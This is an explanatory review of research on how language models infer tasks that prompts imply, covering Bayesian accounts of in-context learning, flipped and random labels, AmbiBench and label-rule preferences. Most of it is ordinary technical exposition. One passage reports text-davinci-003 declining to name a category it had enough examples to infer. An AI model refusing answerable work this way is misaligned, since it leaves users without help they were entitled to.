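# When a Language Model Silently Guesses Which Task It Has Been Given

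## How a prompt can imply a task without stating it

Large language models are programs that learn to predict text from very large collections of it. People use them by writing a prompt, which the model then continues or answers. Many prompts state a task outright, such as "translate this into German". Others only imply one, as these two lines do:

```
Canberra: Australia
Nairobi:
```

The answer is Kenya if the task is to name the country, and Africa if the task is to name the continent. Australia is both a country and a continent, so the first line fits either task, and nothing else in the prompt shows which one is meant. A model can still answer in one word, and a reader can't tell from that word that the model had to choose between two tasks.

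A prompt can imply a task through demonstrations, which are worked input-output pairs that show what the prompt's writer wants. In-context learning means performing a task from such demonstrations, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers set by training). *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The prompt ran "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 put the highest probability on "Polish", although no line mentions nationality. In this example, the intended task (the one the writer had in mind) matched the guessed task (the one the model's output shows it to be performing).

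A prompt can also suggest a task through format cues, which are features of its layout such as labels, arrows, blanks, field names and the order of items. In the Nairobi prompt, the colon and the line break suggest a lookup table with one entry missing. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) presented the same classification tasks in two layouts, one with an arrow before each label and the other with lines marked "Q:" and "A:". One of the models tested, T0++, responded to the arrow layout with invalid answers, typically nouns, when the task called for the letter X or Y. Much of the benefit of demonstrations may even come from their format cues, since in some 2022 experiments wrong labels barely hurt performance. Newer models can also be sensitive to the form of the prompt. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*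 (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B for the antonyms of one set of words and found that accuracy varied by a factor of four with the style and wording of the prompt.

A prompt has task ambiguity when it fits two or more tasks that would give different answers. Tamkin and colleagues distinguish this from a clear task with an ambiguous input, such as deciding whom "her" refers to in "the nurse handed the doctor her phone". The sentence doesn't contain enough information to decide. One well-chosen demonstration can resolve task ambiguity, but confirming the task doesn't resolve an ambiguous input. For example, if an instruction above a list of cities reads "name the country" and the next entry is "Tripoli:", the answer could be Libya or Lebanon, since each has a Tripoli. Adding "Lyon: France" would confirm the task without showing which Tripoli is meant.

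### Inference over hidden tasks

Xie and colleagues explain in-context learning as a by-product of ordinary text prediction. In their theory a hidden "concept" governs each training document from start to finish. A short biography, for instance, tends to run from name to nationality to occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far. When the text is a row of demonstrations, the same inference picks out what the demonstrations share, and that shared concept works as the task. For a finite list of tasks the account comes down to one formula:

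$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_t P(t \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, t)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is a possible answer and t is a task. P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the prompt, and P(y | x, t) is the probability of the answer given both. Xie and colleagues write an integral over concepts, and the sum is the discrete version. By Bayes' rule, P(t | x) is proportional to the task's prior probability times the likelihood of the prompt under that task. The prior reflects how common the task was in the training text.

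Suppose the prior probability is 0.8 for "name the country" and 0.2 for "name the continent". The line "Canberra: Australia" has likelihood 1 under both tasks, so it leaves these probabilities unchanged. The answer Kenya therefore gets probability 0.8 and Africa 0.2. A model that always gives its most likely answer, which is the kind Xie and colleagues analyse, will answer Kenya every time, so the reader never sees that Africa had a probability of 0.2.

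If the line "Lima: South America" is then added to the prompt, its likelihood is 1 under the continent task and, allowing for occasional errors, 0.01 under the country task. Multiplying by the earlier probabilities gives 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for continent and 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 for country. Dividing by their total, 0.208, gives the continent task a probability of about 0.96.

| Lines before "Nairobi:" | Country | Continent | Likeliest answer |
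|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra: Australia | 0.80 | 0.20 | Kenya |
| Canberra: Australia; Perth: Australia | 0.80 | 0.20 | Kenya |
| Canberra: Australia; Lima: South America | 0.04 | 0.96 | Africa |
| Canberra: Australia; Lima: Peru | 0.998 | 0.002 | Kenya |

The second row shows why the number of demonstrations is a poor measure of a prompt's clarity. A demonstration helps only if the rival tasks would give different answers for it. Xie and colleagues' theorem includes this as a distinguishability condition. If each rival task predicts the examples differently enough from the intended one, the model's error falls to the lowest possible level as examples are added. The difference must exceed the error caused by the prompt's form, which is odd because ordinary biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

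The theory makes the idealized assumption that the model has learned the distribution of its training text exactly. It also assumes that no separator between examples is much likelier under one concept than under another, which excludes cases where the separator itself is a strong clue to the task. The supporting experiments used small networks and an artificial dataset, on which in-context learning depended on the presence of hidden concepts. For a commercial model, the formula is best read as a description of behaviour, although researchers have since found that some networks internally represent words that name the task.

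### Definitions from 2026

Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, define task ambiguity as 1 minus the probability of the most likely task given the prompt. The Nairobi prompt has an ambiguity of 0.2, and adding the Lima line lowers it to 0.04. They also prove that the model's probability for an answer differs from what the most likely task alone would give by at most the ambiguity plus an error left over from training. For the Nairobi prompt, Kenya gets 0.8, while a pure country task would give it 1, so ambiguity accounts for the whole gap of 0.2. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a November review by Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), keeps both the definition and the split between training error and ambiguity.

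This number measures how concentrated the probabilities are, not whether they favor the intended task. If an author wants countries but types "Lima: South America" by mistake, the prompt's ambiguity is only 0.04, and the author will get the wrong answer.

Demonstrations can also make a prompt more ambiguous, a possibility that Jiao, Lai and their co-authors say earlier theory missed. If the priors are instead 0.999 for country and 0.001 for continent, one line about Lima raises the probability of continent to 0.09. Ambiguity therefore rises from 0.001 to 0.09, and the model still answers Kenya. A second line of the same kind, such as "Oslo: Europe", is needed to raise the probability of continent to 0.91. Their guarantee that error shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations therefore holds only if each demonstration is clear enough to outweigh the imbalance in the priors. It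 also assumes that the demonstrations favour the same task as the bare query, so it doesn't cover a person who wants something unusual.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) adds a step before task retrieval. In its model of cue-based task retrieval, a prompt first activates a "key", which is a salient word or structural pattern. The key brings up a task, and the task produces the answer. The sum in the formula therefore runs over pairs of keys and tasks. Errors can occur because the prompt activates the wrong key, or because the right key brings up the task that most often accompanies it in training text, even when the prompt calls for a different one. One of the paper's examples asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models answer "walk", which suits the short distance but ignores that the car has to be there to be washed.

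Hu and colleagues tested the idea on 500 everyday questions of this sort, each with two options. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.8% for GPT-5.2, 16.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36.4% for DeepSeek V3.2. The questions deliberately contain tempting shortcuts, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. They also don't confirm the mechanism, because, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, the evidence is behavioural and they could not observe the probabilities of keys and tasks or the training frequencies. Another of their results counts against a simple version of the frequency explanation. In a separate set of 2,925 questions about which of two scientists fits a description, every model setting made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. They suggest that specific associations, such as between a person and an award, matter more than fame.

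Better inference cannot remove every error, because two people with different tasks may type the same prompt. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, call this task aliasing. In their example, patients report pain as a whole number from 1 to 10. Patients with different conditions, who need different treatment, can send the same number, so some error remains even with unlimited data and a perfect model. Suppose 80 of every 100 people who send the Nairobi prompt want the country. Always answering Kenya satisfies 80 of them, the most that single-word answers can. Drawing the answer at random in proportion to the probabilities satisfies 68 on average (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

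The obvious remedy is to state the task. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) treats a written description as a prior over tasks and calculates how many demonstrations it replaces. In a regression problem with five unknown coefficients, a very specific description that is certain to concern the right task is worth about 106 demonstrations. If there is a one-in-ten chance that it concerns the wrong task, it is worth only 4.7 before any demonstrations arrive. Pretrained language models that answered without reasoning first benefited far less from highly specific descriptions than an ideal Bayesian predictor would. These figures are specific to regression and will not carry over to lists of cities, but adding the words "name the continent" to the Nairobi prompt would settle which task is meant, while adding more Australian cities would not.

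### Five questions about a guess

Whether a model handled an implied task well is really several questions, and a model can pass on one and fail on another.

1. Does the guessed task match the intended task?
2. Can the model put its guess into words? Articulation is stating the guessed task or rule when someone asks for it.
3. Does the model volunteer it? Disclosure is stating the guessed task, or the fact that there was a choice, in the ordinary answer, without a separate question about it. "Kenya, if you want countries" would count. A model that settles an ambiguity without disclosure has made a silent choice.
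4. Is the statement faithful, meaning that it matches what the output actually does? A model that announces continents and then answers Kenya has made an unfaithful statement.
5. Does the model raise false alarms, that is, choices that the prompt had already settled? Asking "country or continent?" after "Lima: South America" and "Oslo: Europe" would be one.

In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) found that models can predict labels more accurately than the rules they state would. They gave four open models 100 or 200 labelled examples of a hidden rule about attributes with low, medium or high values. They first checked that all the permitted rules that fitted the examples would give the same labels, so ambiguity in the examples could not explain errors. When the models predicted new labels directly, they were right 67% to 83% of the time. When the experimenters applied the rules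 that the same models had stated, accuracy was 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance. For 32% to 39% of the labels that a model had predicted correctly, its stated rule gave the opposite label. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the rules were artificial, but the result is a reason not to treat a good answer as proof that a model can report its task, or a stated task as proof of what the model did.

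Disclosure matters because a silent wrong guess is hard to notice. "Africa" is a correct answer for Nairobi if the task is to name the continent, so only someone who knows that the intended task is to name the country can see the mistake. Even then, it shows only on inputs where the two tasks have different answers. For "Perth:" both tasks give Australia, so checking that input would not reveal the wrong guess. Yang and colleagues trace some wrong answers to this kind of mix-up. When the intended task is to name the company behind a product, ambiguous demonstrations can trigger the competing task of naming the product's country.

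The model still gives the other task 20% after the Nairobi prompt, but its uncertainty is a weak signal of such errors when it is confidently wrong. On the questions about scientists, Hu and colleagues tried several standard uncertainty measures on the answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The measures scored between 0.53 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. A checker that could compare each answer with full profiles of both scientists scored 0.987. For an implied task, a checker would need to know the author's intention, which the prompt left out.

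## Lists of examples with wrong labels

A list of demonstrations gives a model several clues at once: what the inputs look like, which words count as answers, how the pairs sit on the page, and which answer goes with which input. Experimenters can find out how much the last clue matters by making it wrong. Take this list of film reviews:

```
The plot drags badly: positive
A joy from start to finish: negative
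I laughed all the way through:
```

A model that answers "negative" is following the list, while one that answers "positive" is doing ordinary sentiment classification, which sorts text by whether its author approves. Ordinary sentiment classification suits the inputs and the label words, but it contradicts both demonstrations.

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels in demonstrations with random labels from the same set. They tested six language models, from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion), using two methods with each, and counted these combinations as "12 models" in their abstract. The direct method picks the label that is most probable given the input, while the channel method picks the label that makes the input most probable. The 26 datasets included sentiment, paraphrase,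 hate speech and multiple-choice questions, and a prompt normally held 16 demonstrations. They tested the two largest models on only six of the datasets.

Random labels lowered most models' scores by 0 to 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification (measured by F1, a score that weights all classes equally) and 1.7 points of accuracy on multiple choice. Even when every label was wrong, models kept 92% to 100% of the benefit of demonstrations in three of the four combinations of model and task type that Min and colleagues checked. In the fourth, GPT-J on classification, the score fell by nearly 10 points.

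The other clues mattered more. Starting from demonstrations with random labels, the experimenters changed one further thing at a time:

| Change to the demonstrations | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Unrelated sentences in place of the inputs | 3 to 16 points lower in three of four set-ups |
| Random English words in place of the labels | 5 to 16 points lower with the direct method, 0 to 2 with the channel method |
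| Inputs alone or labels alone, with no pairing | Close to having no demonstrations, or worse |

One result comes close to showing that a model can identify a task from format. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large with extra training in in-context learning, kept 95% of the benefit of examples on classification when the prompt paired unrelated sentences with random labels. Only the layout and the label words in that prompt were informative. Besides the layout, the prompt needed either the right label words or relevant inputs.

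Min and colleagues suggest that a model may ignore the task in the demonstrations and rely on what it learned in training. Random labels are weak evidence for this because they don't demonstrate a different task. In a two-label task, about half of them are correct, so on average they favour neither ordinary sentiment classification nor its reverse. Under the hidden-task formula, the prior then determines which task is more probable. A careful person given such a list might also conclude that the labeller was careless and classify the sentiment anyway. A test of whether a model replaces one task with another needs labels that are wrong in a consistent way.

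### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated two abilities that ordinary demonstrations mix together. Task recognition means identifying a known task from the inputs and labels, then applying knowledge from training. Task learning means learning a new input-label mapping from the pairs. If a model relies only on recognition, shuffling the labels among the inputs should not change its prediction, because it doesn't use the pairing.

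They compared three conditions on 16 classification datasets, with models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families:

| Condition | Label on a glowing review | What can raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | Recognition and learning |
| Random | positive or negative, by chance | Recognition |
| Abstract | 0 or 1, consistent within a prompt | Learning |

In the abstract condition, the prompt also omitted any wording that named the task. The experimenters drew a new assignment of symbols for every prompt because they had found that a trained model tends to associate even "0" with "negative".

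Scores with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew and as demonstrations were added. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, already beat chance by about 10 points with eight demonstrations. With abstract labels, small models gained little from extra demonstrations, while large ones improved steadily. With 32 demonstrations, the largest models scored well above their own random-label results. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 demonstrations to match their results with correct labels. LLaMA-65B also improved but didn't match its correct-label results. The gains were smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

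So models of every size could recognise tasks, and the ability to learn them came with scale. But the abstract condition may overstate how much a model learns. Given film reviews marked 0 and 1, a model could recognise sentiment classification from the reviews and learn only which digit means "positive". Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what looks like learning may be an advanced form of recognition.

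### Flipped and unrelated labels

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped every label, as in the film list above, and gave 16 demonstrations per class. They scored answers against the true labels, so accuracy below 50% on these tasks with two labels means the model is following the flipped list. Accuracy for OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, so it gave the flipped answer 77.5% of the time. If it had reversed every answer it gave with correct labels, it would have scored 9.7%. The GPT-3 models fell no further than chance, and small models in other families often stayed above it.

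An ideal guesser would switch to the reversed task after only a few flipped labels. Suppose the prior probability of reversed sentiment is one in a million and 1% of labels are expected to be mistakes. Each flipped label then multiplies the odds of the reversed task by 99, so after four of them it is about 96 times as likely as the ordinary task. A small model that still gave ordinary labels after 32 flipped ones was therefore performing a familiar task instead of the one shown. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. If someone had swapped the two label names by accident, ordinary sentiment would be the intended task, and the small model's labels would be the intended ones.

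Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar", and small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. In another test, which didn't resemble any everyday task, each input was a list of 16 numbers, and the label showed which side of a hidden threshold it fell on. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 beat chance by 19 points, and smaller models in its family by no more than 9. This is better evidence of learning than relabelled sentiment, although code-davinci-002 still made many errors.

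Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, strengthened both learning from examples and prior expectations in Flan-PaLM, Google's instruction-tuned version of PaLM. With unrelated labels, the smallest Flan-PaLM model beat the smallest PaLM model by 9.6 points. With flipped labels, PaLM's accuracy went as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance. Wei and colleagues conclude that tuning strengthened prior expectations more than learning. However, the comparison covers only one model family, and text-davinci-002, which was also instruction-tuned, followed flipped labels most of the time.

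All of these models are now outdated, and the size thresholds have not held up well. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), a comparison of network designs, found that every model tested, including those with little more than a billion weights, could learn flipped labels on some tasks.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, got a more mixed result from eight open models of 1 to 12 billion weights. With eight flipped demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the flipped label for 52.6% of film-review sentences and the true label for 47.4%. On news topics, which have four labels, 43.9% of its answers matched the true label, 20.8% matched the flipped label and 35.3% matched neither. The paper's main measure, the "semantic override rate", counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can match both, so the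 reported rate of exactly zero is not evidence that models can't flip labels. The prompts also opened with an instruction to classify the sentiment, so a model that gave true labels was following the instruction but contradicting the demonstrations.

These experiments could not have detected disclosure, such as the remark "your labels look reversed." Min and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels, and Krishna Kumar let the model write at most three tokens (words or pieces of words).

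### When labels matter

Other researchers soon disputed the claim that correct labels hardly matter. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reported a gap of up to 80 points between correct and entirely wrong labels, for GPT-J on a hate speech dataset. Across 17 datasets, accuracy fell by an average of about 0.31 points for each percentage point of labels made wrong. At that rate, making half the labels wrong would lower accuracy by about 15 points, far more than the average loss that Min and colleagues found. The rate ranged from slightly negative to 0.815. Where it was close to zero, the model could barely do the task even with correct labels, so its insensitivity to labels isn't a sign that it recognised the task.

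The channel method was less sensitive to wrong labels than the direct method. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* used the direct method and plain accuracy for its counterexample.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, examined the probabilities models gave to answers as well as the answers themselves. Random labels lowered the probability that LLaMa-2-70B gave to the correct answer on all nine of their tasks. Accuracy can miss such a change because the most likely answer may stay the same. They also point out that Min's team mostly used 16 demonstrations and tested only one model above 20 billion weights, although random labels do more harm in longer lists and affect larger models more.

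They then built a task that no model could have seen in training, in which the model had to identify which of two of the paper's authors wrote a private message. LLaMa-2 models did this significantly better than chance, so they must have learned something from the pairs. But when labels opposed a preference from training, performance levelled off before the models had fully adopted the new mapping. Extra instructions in the prompt helped but did not fix this.

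A model can answer correctly on an unfamiliar task while only partly understanding it. In Liu and colleagues' hidden-rule experiments, the rules that models stated tended to include irrelevant attributes and allow too many values of the relevant ones. Ignoring a wrong label is therefore good evidence of a substituted familiar task only if the labels are consistent, the model can do the familiar task, and no instruction names that task.

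### Recognition and learning inside the network

Later work looked for the two abilities inside the network. An attention head is a small part of a network layer that brings information from selected earlier words to the current position. A logit is the raw score a network gives a possible next word, and a logit margin is the difference between two such scores.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, sorted attention heads by their effect on these scores. Recognition heads push the output towards the label words as a group, while learning heads widen the margin between the correct label and the others. They tested six open models with 3 to 34 billion weights, and their main results are averages over seven datasets for Llama3-8B.

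They then switched off the top 3% of heads for each type, about 30 of the model's 1,024. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were permitted labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed too. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30 points, but the share of permitted labels fell by only about 10. The model still usually answered "positive" or "negative" but more often chose the wrong one.

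Two controls are evidence that the "learning heads" do more than carry knowledge from training. Ordinary demonstrations can't show this, because the right answer is also the familiar one. When the experimenters replaced the labels with digits, which have no familiar link to film reviews, switching off the learning heads still hurt performance about as much as usual. When they scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, which left no mapping to learn, switching off the same heads had little effect.

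The correct label scores higher than the wrong ones after only a few layers, but the label set as a whole beats unrelated words only in deeper layers. At an early layer, for instance, the correct label "positive" might score 3, "negative" 2 and "the" 8, so "positive" already beats "negative", but neither would be the output yet. This order doesn't mean that the model learns a task before knowing what the task is, because Yang, Cho and Inoue measure recognition by whether label words beat all other words, which is narrower than Pan's idea of identifying a known task.

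The abilities may also be less distinct than their names suggest. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found a separate "task recognition head" in a simplified setting, but showed that this circuit can also handle new tasks if the network is large enough and its training data diverse enough.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) shows how strongly the labels in the examples can restrict a model's answer. Liu gave six models, with up to 8 billion weights and no instruction tuning, eight labeled descriptions of animals and had them label another as "dog" or "cat". When all eight labels were "cat", accuracy on dogs was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. That failure is reasonable in one respect, since eight identical labels fit the task "always answer cat". When the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, four models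 put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

Liu argues that this contradicts the Bayesian account, because varied nonsense matches no coherent task, so sensible answers should remain possible. But "reply with one of the words in the label column" is also a task, and the nonsense list fits that task better than it fits naming animals. Evidence from inside the model is more informative. In Llama-3.2-1B, when all eight labels were "cat", the middle layers favoured the familiar answer, "dog", nearly 100% of the time, but the upper layers reversed this and "dog" never reached the output.

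The position of a demonstration also mattered. After seven misleading labels, one correctly labelled demonstration just before the query raised accuracy from 0% to 100%. The same demonstration had no effect at the top of the list. A guesser that weighed every line equally would have performed the same on both lists.

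## Sentences that fit two classification rules

Demonstrations can leave a task open even when every label is correct. Tamkin and colleagues built a benchmark called AmbiBench from such cases in 2022. In a simplified layout, one of its prompts runs:

```
The hawk is in the canyon: X
The director is in the museum: Y
The hiker is in the meadow:
```

In the first sentence, the hawk is an animal and the canyon is outdoors, so the label X could mean "mentions an animal" or "mentions an outdoor place". The second sentence doesn't settle which, because the director is a human and the museum is indoors, so both rules give it the same label. In the third, the hiker is human and the meadow is outdoors, so the label would be Y under the animal rule and X under the outdoor rule. The benchmark's label is X, which shows that the label depends on the place rather than the subject.

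The third label decides only between those two rules. A rule about first letters also fits all three lines, because "hawk" and "hiker" begin with h and "director" doesn't. People ignore that rule because hardly anyone would want it. In the hidden-task formula, this means it has a tiny prior probability. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that real prompts can fit many more than two tasks.

AmbiBench has six tasks in three pairs, and every sentence carries both features of its pair:

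| First feature | Second feature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human or animal | Indoor or outdoor place | The bear is in the museum |
| Religious or secular leader | "He" or "she" | She is in the museum with the rabbi |
| Proper or common noun | Negated or not | Paul Atreides may not be in the film studio |

A program filled these templates from short word lists. The labels X and Y give no clue to the task.

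### Two demonstrations and an instruction

In the first experiment, each prompt began with an instruction, followed by two labelled sentences that fitted both rules and a third sentence that the two rules would label differently. The informative version of the instruction named the feature, as in "Output 'X' if the sentence contains an animal and 'Y' otherwise". The redacted version replaced the feature with the words "category withheld". Each model answered 720 prompts of each kind.

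With the redacted instruction, nobody can expect to score above 50% overall, because either feature is equally likely to be the intended one. People and many of the models scored about 50%. A few models scored lower because they often answered with something other than X or Y. The scoring would also have counted a reply such as "this fits two rules" as wrong.

When the intended feature was negation, people scored 100% without being told what to look for. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation is especially noticeable to people. The score reflected a preference for negation rather than a better reading of the prompt, because a person who always sorted by negation would score 0% whenever the intended feature was the proper noun.

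With the informative instruction, people were perfect on five of the six tasks. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002, both trained with human feedback, came close. Every other model did poorly, including the original davinci, which has 175 billion weights but no feedback training, and smaller models that had been trained with feedback. So in 2022 a model needed both size and feedback training to follow a one-line instruction reliably. The human result is less precise than it looks because 33 people answered one prompt each, which is five or six answers per task.

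### One to twenty demonstrations

The second experiment always redacted the instruction, so people and models had to infer the task from labelled examples. They labelled twenty sentences in a row and were given the correct label after each one. Tamkin and colleagues recruited 96 people, 16 per task, and also compared the models with an ideal Bayesian learner. This learner guesses at random until the labels leave only one possible feature, and makes no mistakes afterwards.

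After the first labelled sentence, the learner has one possible rule left for each feature, and each further sentence has an even chance of separating the two. Five labelled sentences are therefore enough to identify the task 15 times out of 16. A truly ideal learner would do slightly better than this one early on, because the two remaining rules often give the same label, in which case it doesn't matter which is right.

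Both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were more accurate than the human participants, who did about as well as Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a 178-billion-weight model from the company AI21, and OpenAI's much smaller curie. Curie consistently beat davinci, which is about 26 times as large, so size alone didn't help here either. Feedback training lowered accuracy at curie's size but raised it sharply at davinci's. By the end of the list, even the smallest models answered X or Y every time, so their errors came from failing to find the rule, not from misunderstanding the format.

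All the models fell well short of the ideal learner. Tamkin and colleagues also warn against calling the best models superhuman, because the participants were a single sample of online workers who may have tired over twenty sentences.

The accuracy of newer models still depends on whether the demonstrations rule out other tasks. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, gave two Qwen models, the larger with 235 billion weights, lists of two, four or eight demonstrations about sports or people. Some lists were ambiguous and others identified the task. The models answered the same test questions more accurately when the list identified the task, and the gap generally widened as the lists grew.

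Reasoning before answering may close much of the remaining gap between models and an ideal learner. In a 2026 experiment, Nguyen and colleagues gave models a few numbers and a sentence about where the average of such numbers probably lay. They told the models that the sentence had a 10% chance of being wrong, so a model had to judge from the numbers whether to believe it. An ideal predictor gained as much from the sentence as from five extra numbers. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 matched that when they reasoned first, but without reasoning they gained only about as much as from one extra number. The prompt stated the two possibilities and their odds, though, which a list like the one about the hawk doesn't do.

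### Naming the withheld category

Tamkin and colleagues also ran a small test of whether text-davinci-002 could name the category that determined the labels. They showed it twenty labelled sentences followed by the question "What is the [category withheld]?" They collected ten answers per task and sorted them by hand according to whether they named the correct category, a wrong category or no category. The model sometimes gave the right answer, especially for religious leaders and proper nouns, but it struggled with the other four tasks. A typical wrong answer was "animals" when the labels depended on outdoor places.

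text-davinci-003 often replied to the original question that it couldn't answer without further context, although the twenty sentences it had been given almost certainly settled the task. When the question was changed to ask for its "best guess", it named categories, with much the same strengths and weaknesses as text-davinci-002.

These two models had labelled sentences better than people did, so labelling well did not guarantee that a model could name the rule. The wording of the question may explain some of the failures. The reply "The category is withheld" counted as a failure, although it is literally accurate. A model could also label well without having a rule to name, for example by comparing "The boar is in the prairie" with earlier sentences and copying the label of the most similar ones. Tamkin and colleagues call these experiments initial, and larger tests of articulation followed.

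### Training on ambiguous examples

It is unclear why feedback training would help a model choose between two rules. Tamkin and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's training data included prompts with vague instructions and a few examples, which would have trained the models to do this. OpenAI had not released the data, so the researchers tested the idea on davinci, which had no feedback training.

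They fine-tuned davinci (trained it further) on 272 prompts from four of the six tasks. Each prompt contained between 4 and 20 labelled sentences in which both features varied. They then tested the model on the other two tasks, and repeated this so that each pair was left out once. On the unseen tasks, the fine-tuned davinci caught up with text-davinci-002, and over the first eight sentences it appeared to do better.

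In a control experiment, Tamkin and colleagues trained other copies of davinci on the same kinds of sentences but varied only one feature within each prompt, so a boar could become a worm but never a firefighter. These copies didn't improve at all on the unseen tasks, so familiarity with the templates and the X and Y labels can't explain the gain. It probably came from practice at telling two varying features apart. It's less certain how far this skill carries, since the unseen tasks used very similar sentences. Tamkin and colleagues also found the ambiguity in commands for cloud storage.

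This training improved the model's guessing but did not teach it to say when a prompt fitted two rules, because every answer it practised was a single letter. A model trained this way should make fewer wrong guesses, but it would still choose between rules without saying so.

### Which rule a model prefers

AmbiBench measures how quickly a model finds the intended rule. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested which rule a model follows when every demonstration fits more than one rule. They gave the model 16 real texts, such as film and restaurant reviews, each labelled 0 or 1. In one set-up, the reviews labelled 1 were all positive and ended with an exclamation mark, while those labelled 0 were all negative and ended with a full stop.

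They then tested each model on 1,200 texts for which the two features disagreed, such as a glowing review that ended with a full stop. The share of labels that follow each feature shows the model's preference. A score near 50% is hard to interpret because the test sets were balanced, so a model that always answered 1 would score 50% for both features.

The experiments used davinci and text-davinci-002 in January 2023. When the other possible rule was based on final punctuation or length, both models classified by sentiment at least 98% of the time. When it was based on whether the review was of a film or a restaurant, text-davinci-002 classified by sentiment 92% of the time and davinci 56%.

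The models differed more on sentence pairs that are usually classified by whether one sentence follows from the other. The davinci model classified 88.5% of the pairs by genre, such as government documents or fiction, while text-davinci-002 used the usual rule for 66%. Si and colleagues suggest that text-davinci-002's instruction tuning included similar tasks. On toxic comments, neither model showed a clear preference for either rule.

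A preference is useful if it matches what the prompt's author wants. To see what an author with an unusual task could do, Si and colleagues tried four ways of steering the models towards the less usual feature. Without any steering, davinci followed that feature for 46.9% of the test texts on average and text-davinci-002 for 30.5%. The table shows how many percentage points each change added:

| Change to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
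|---|---|---|
| Meaningful label words, such as "short" and "long" | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| An instruction that states the rule | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| A written explanation in each demonstration | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Half of the demonstrations separate the two rules | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Changing two label words helped text-davinci-002 as much as a full instruction did, and slightly more than giving it eight demonstrations that contradicted the usual rule. Instructions did not help davinci, which had no instruction tuning.

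These averages combine very different results. An instruction to sort reviews by source (film or restaurant) raised text-davinci-002's use of that feature from 8% to 99%, but an instruction to sort them by final punctuation raised its use of punctuation from 1% to only about 15%. When half of the demonstrations had labels that matched punctuation but not sentiment, the model still followed sentiment 98% of the time.

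That last result is far from what an ideal learner would do. If the learner assumed that 1% of labels were mistaken, as in the flipped-label calculation, it would still favor the sentiment rule after eight such demonstrations only if it had started by treating the punctuation rule as about nine million billion times less likely than the sentiment rule.

A simpler explanation is that the model had trouble using the punctuation at all, and Si and colleagues do find that models are hard to steer towards features unrelated to meaning. Written explanations brought the punctuation score to 49.5%, but a model that ignored both features would score about the same.

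The same model, text-davinci-002, came close to human accuracy on AmbiBench with a one-line instruction. The instruction probably worked there because sorting sentences by whether they mention an animal doesn't compete with a task as common as sentiment classification. In models of that period, an instruction could decide between two fairly neutral rules but could fail to override a strong bias toward one rule.

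Preferences of this kind also appear with numbers. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-3 favoured functions that rise steadily, though demonstrations could shift this preference.

### Good outcomes and good bets

More capable models can be worse at guessing the intended rule. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners out of 99 submissions, including a task called hindsight neglect.

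Hindsight neglect prompts open with ten worked examples about bets. Each example includes the odds, the outcome and a question about whether the bettor made the right decision. The intended rule is to answer yes if the expected value, meaning the average result over many such bets, is positive. But in all ten examples the good bets win and the bad bets lose, so answering yes if the bettor won fits just as well.

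The two rules give different answers to the final question. In one case, a bettor has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and happens to win. The expected value is 0.94 × (−50) + 0.06 × 5 = −46.70 dollars, so the bet was bad and the intended answer is no. The good-outcome rule gives yes because the bettor won.

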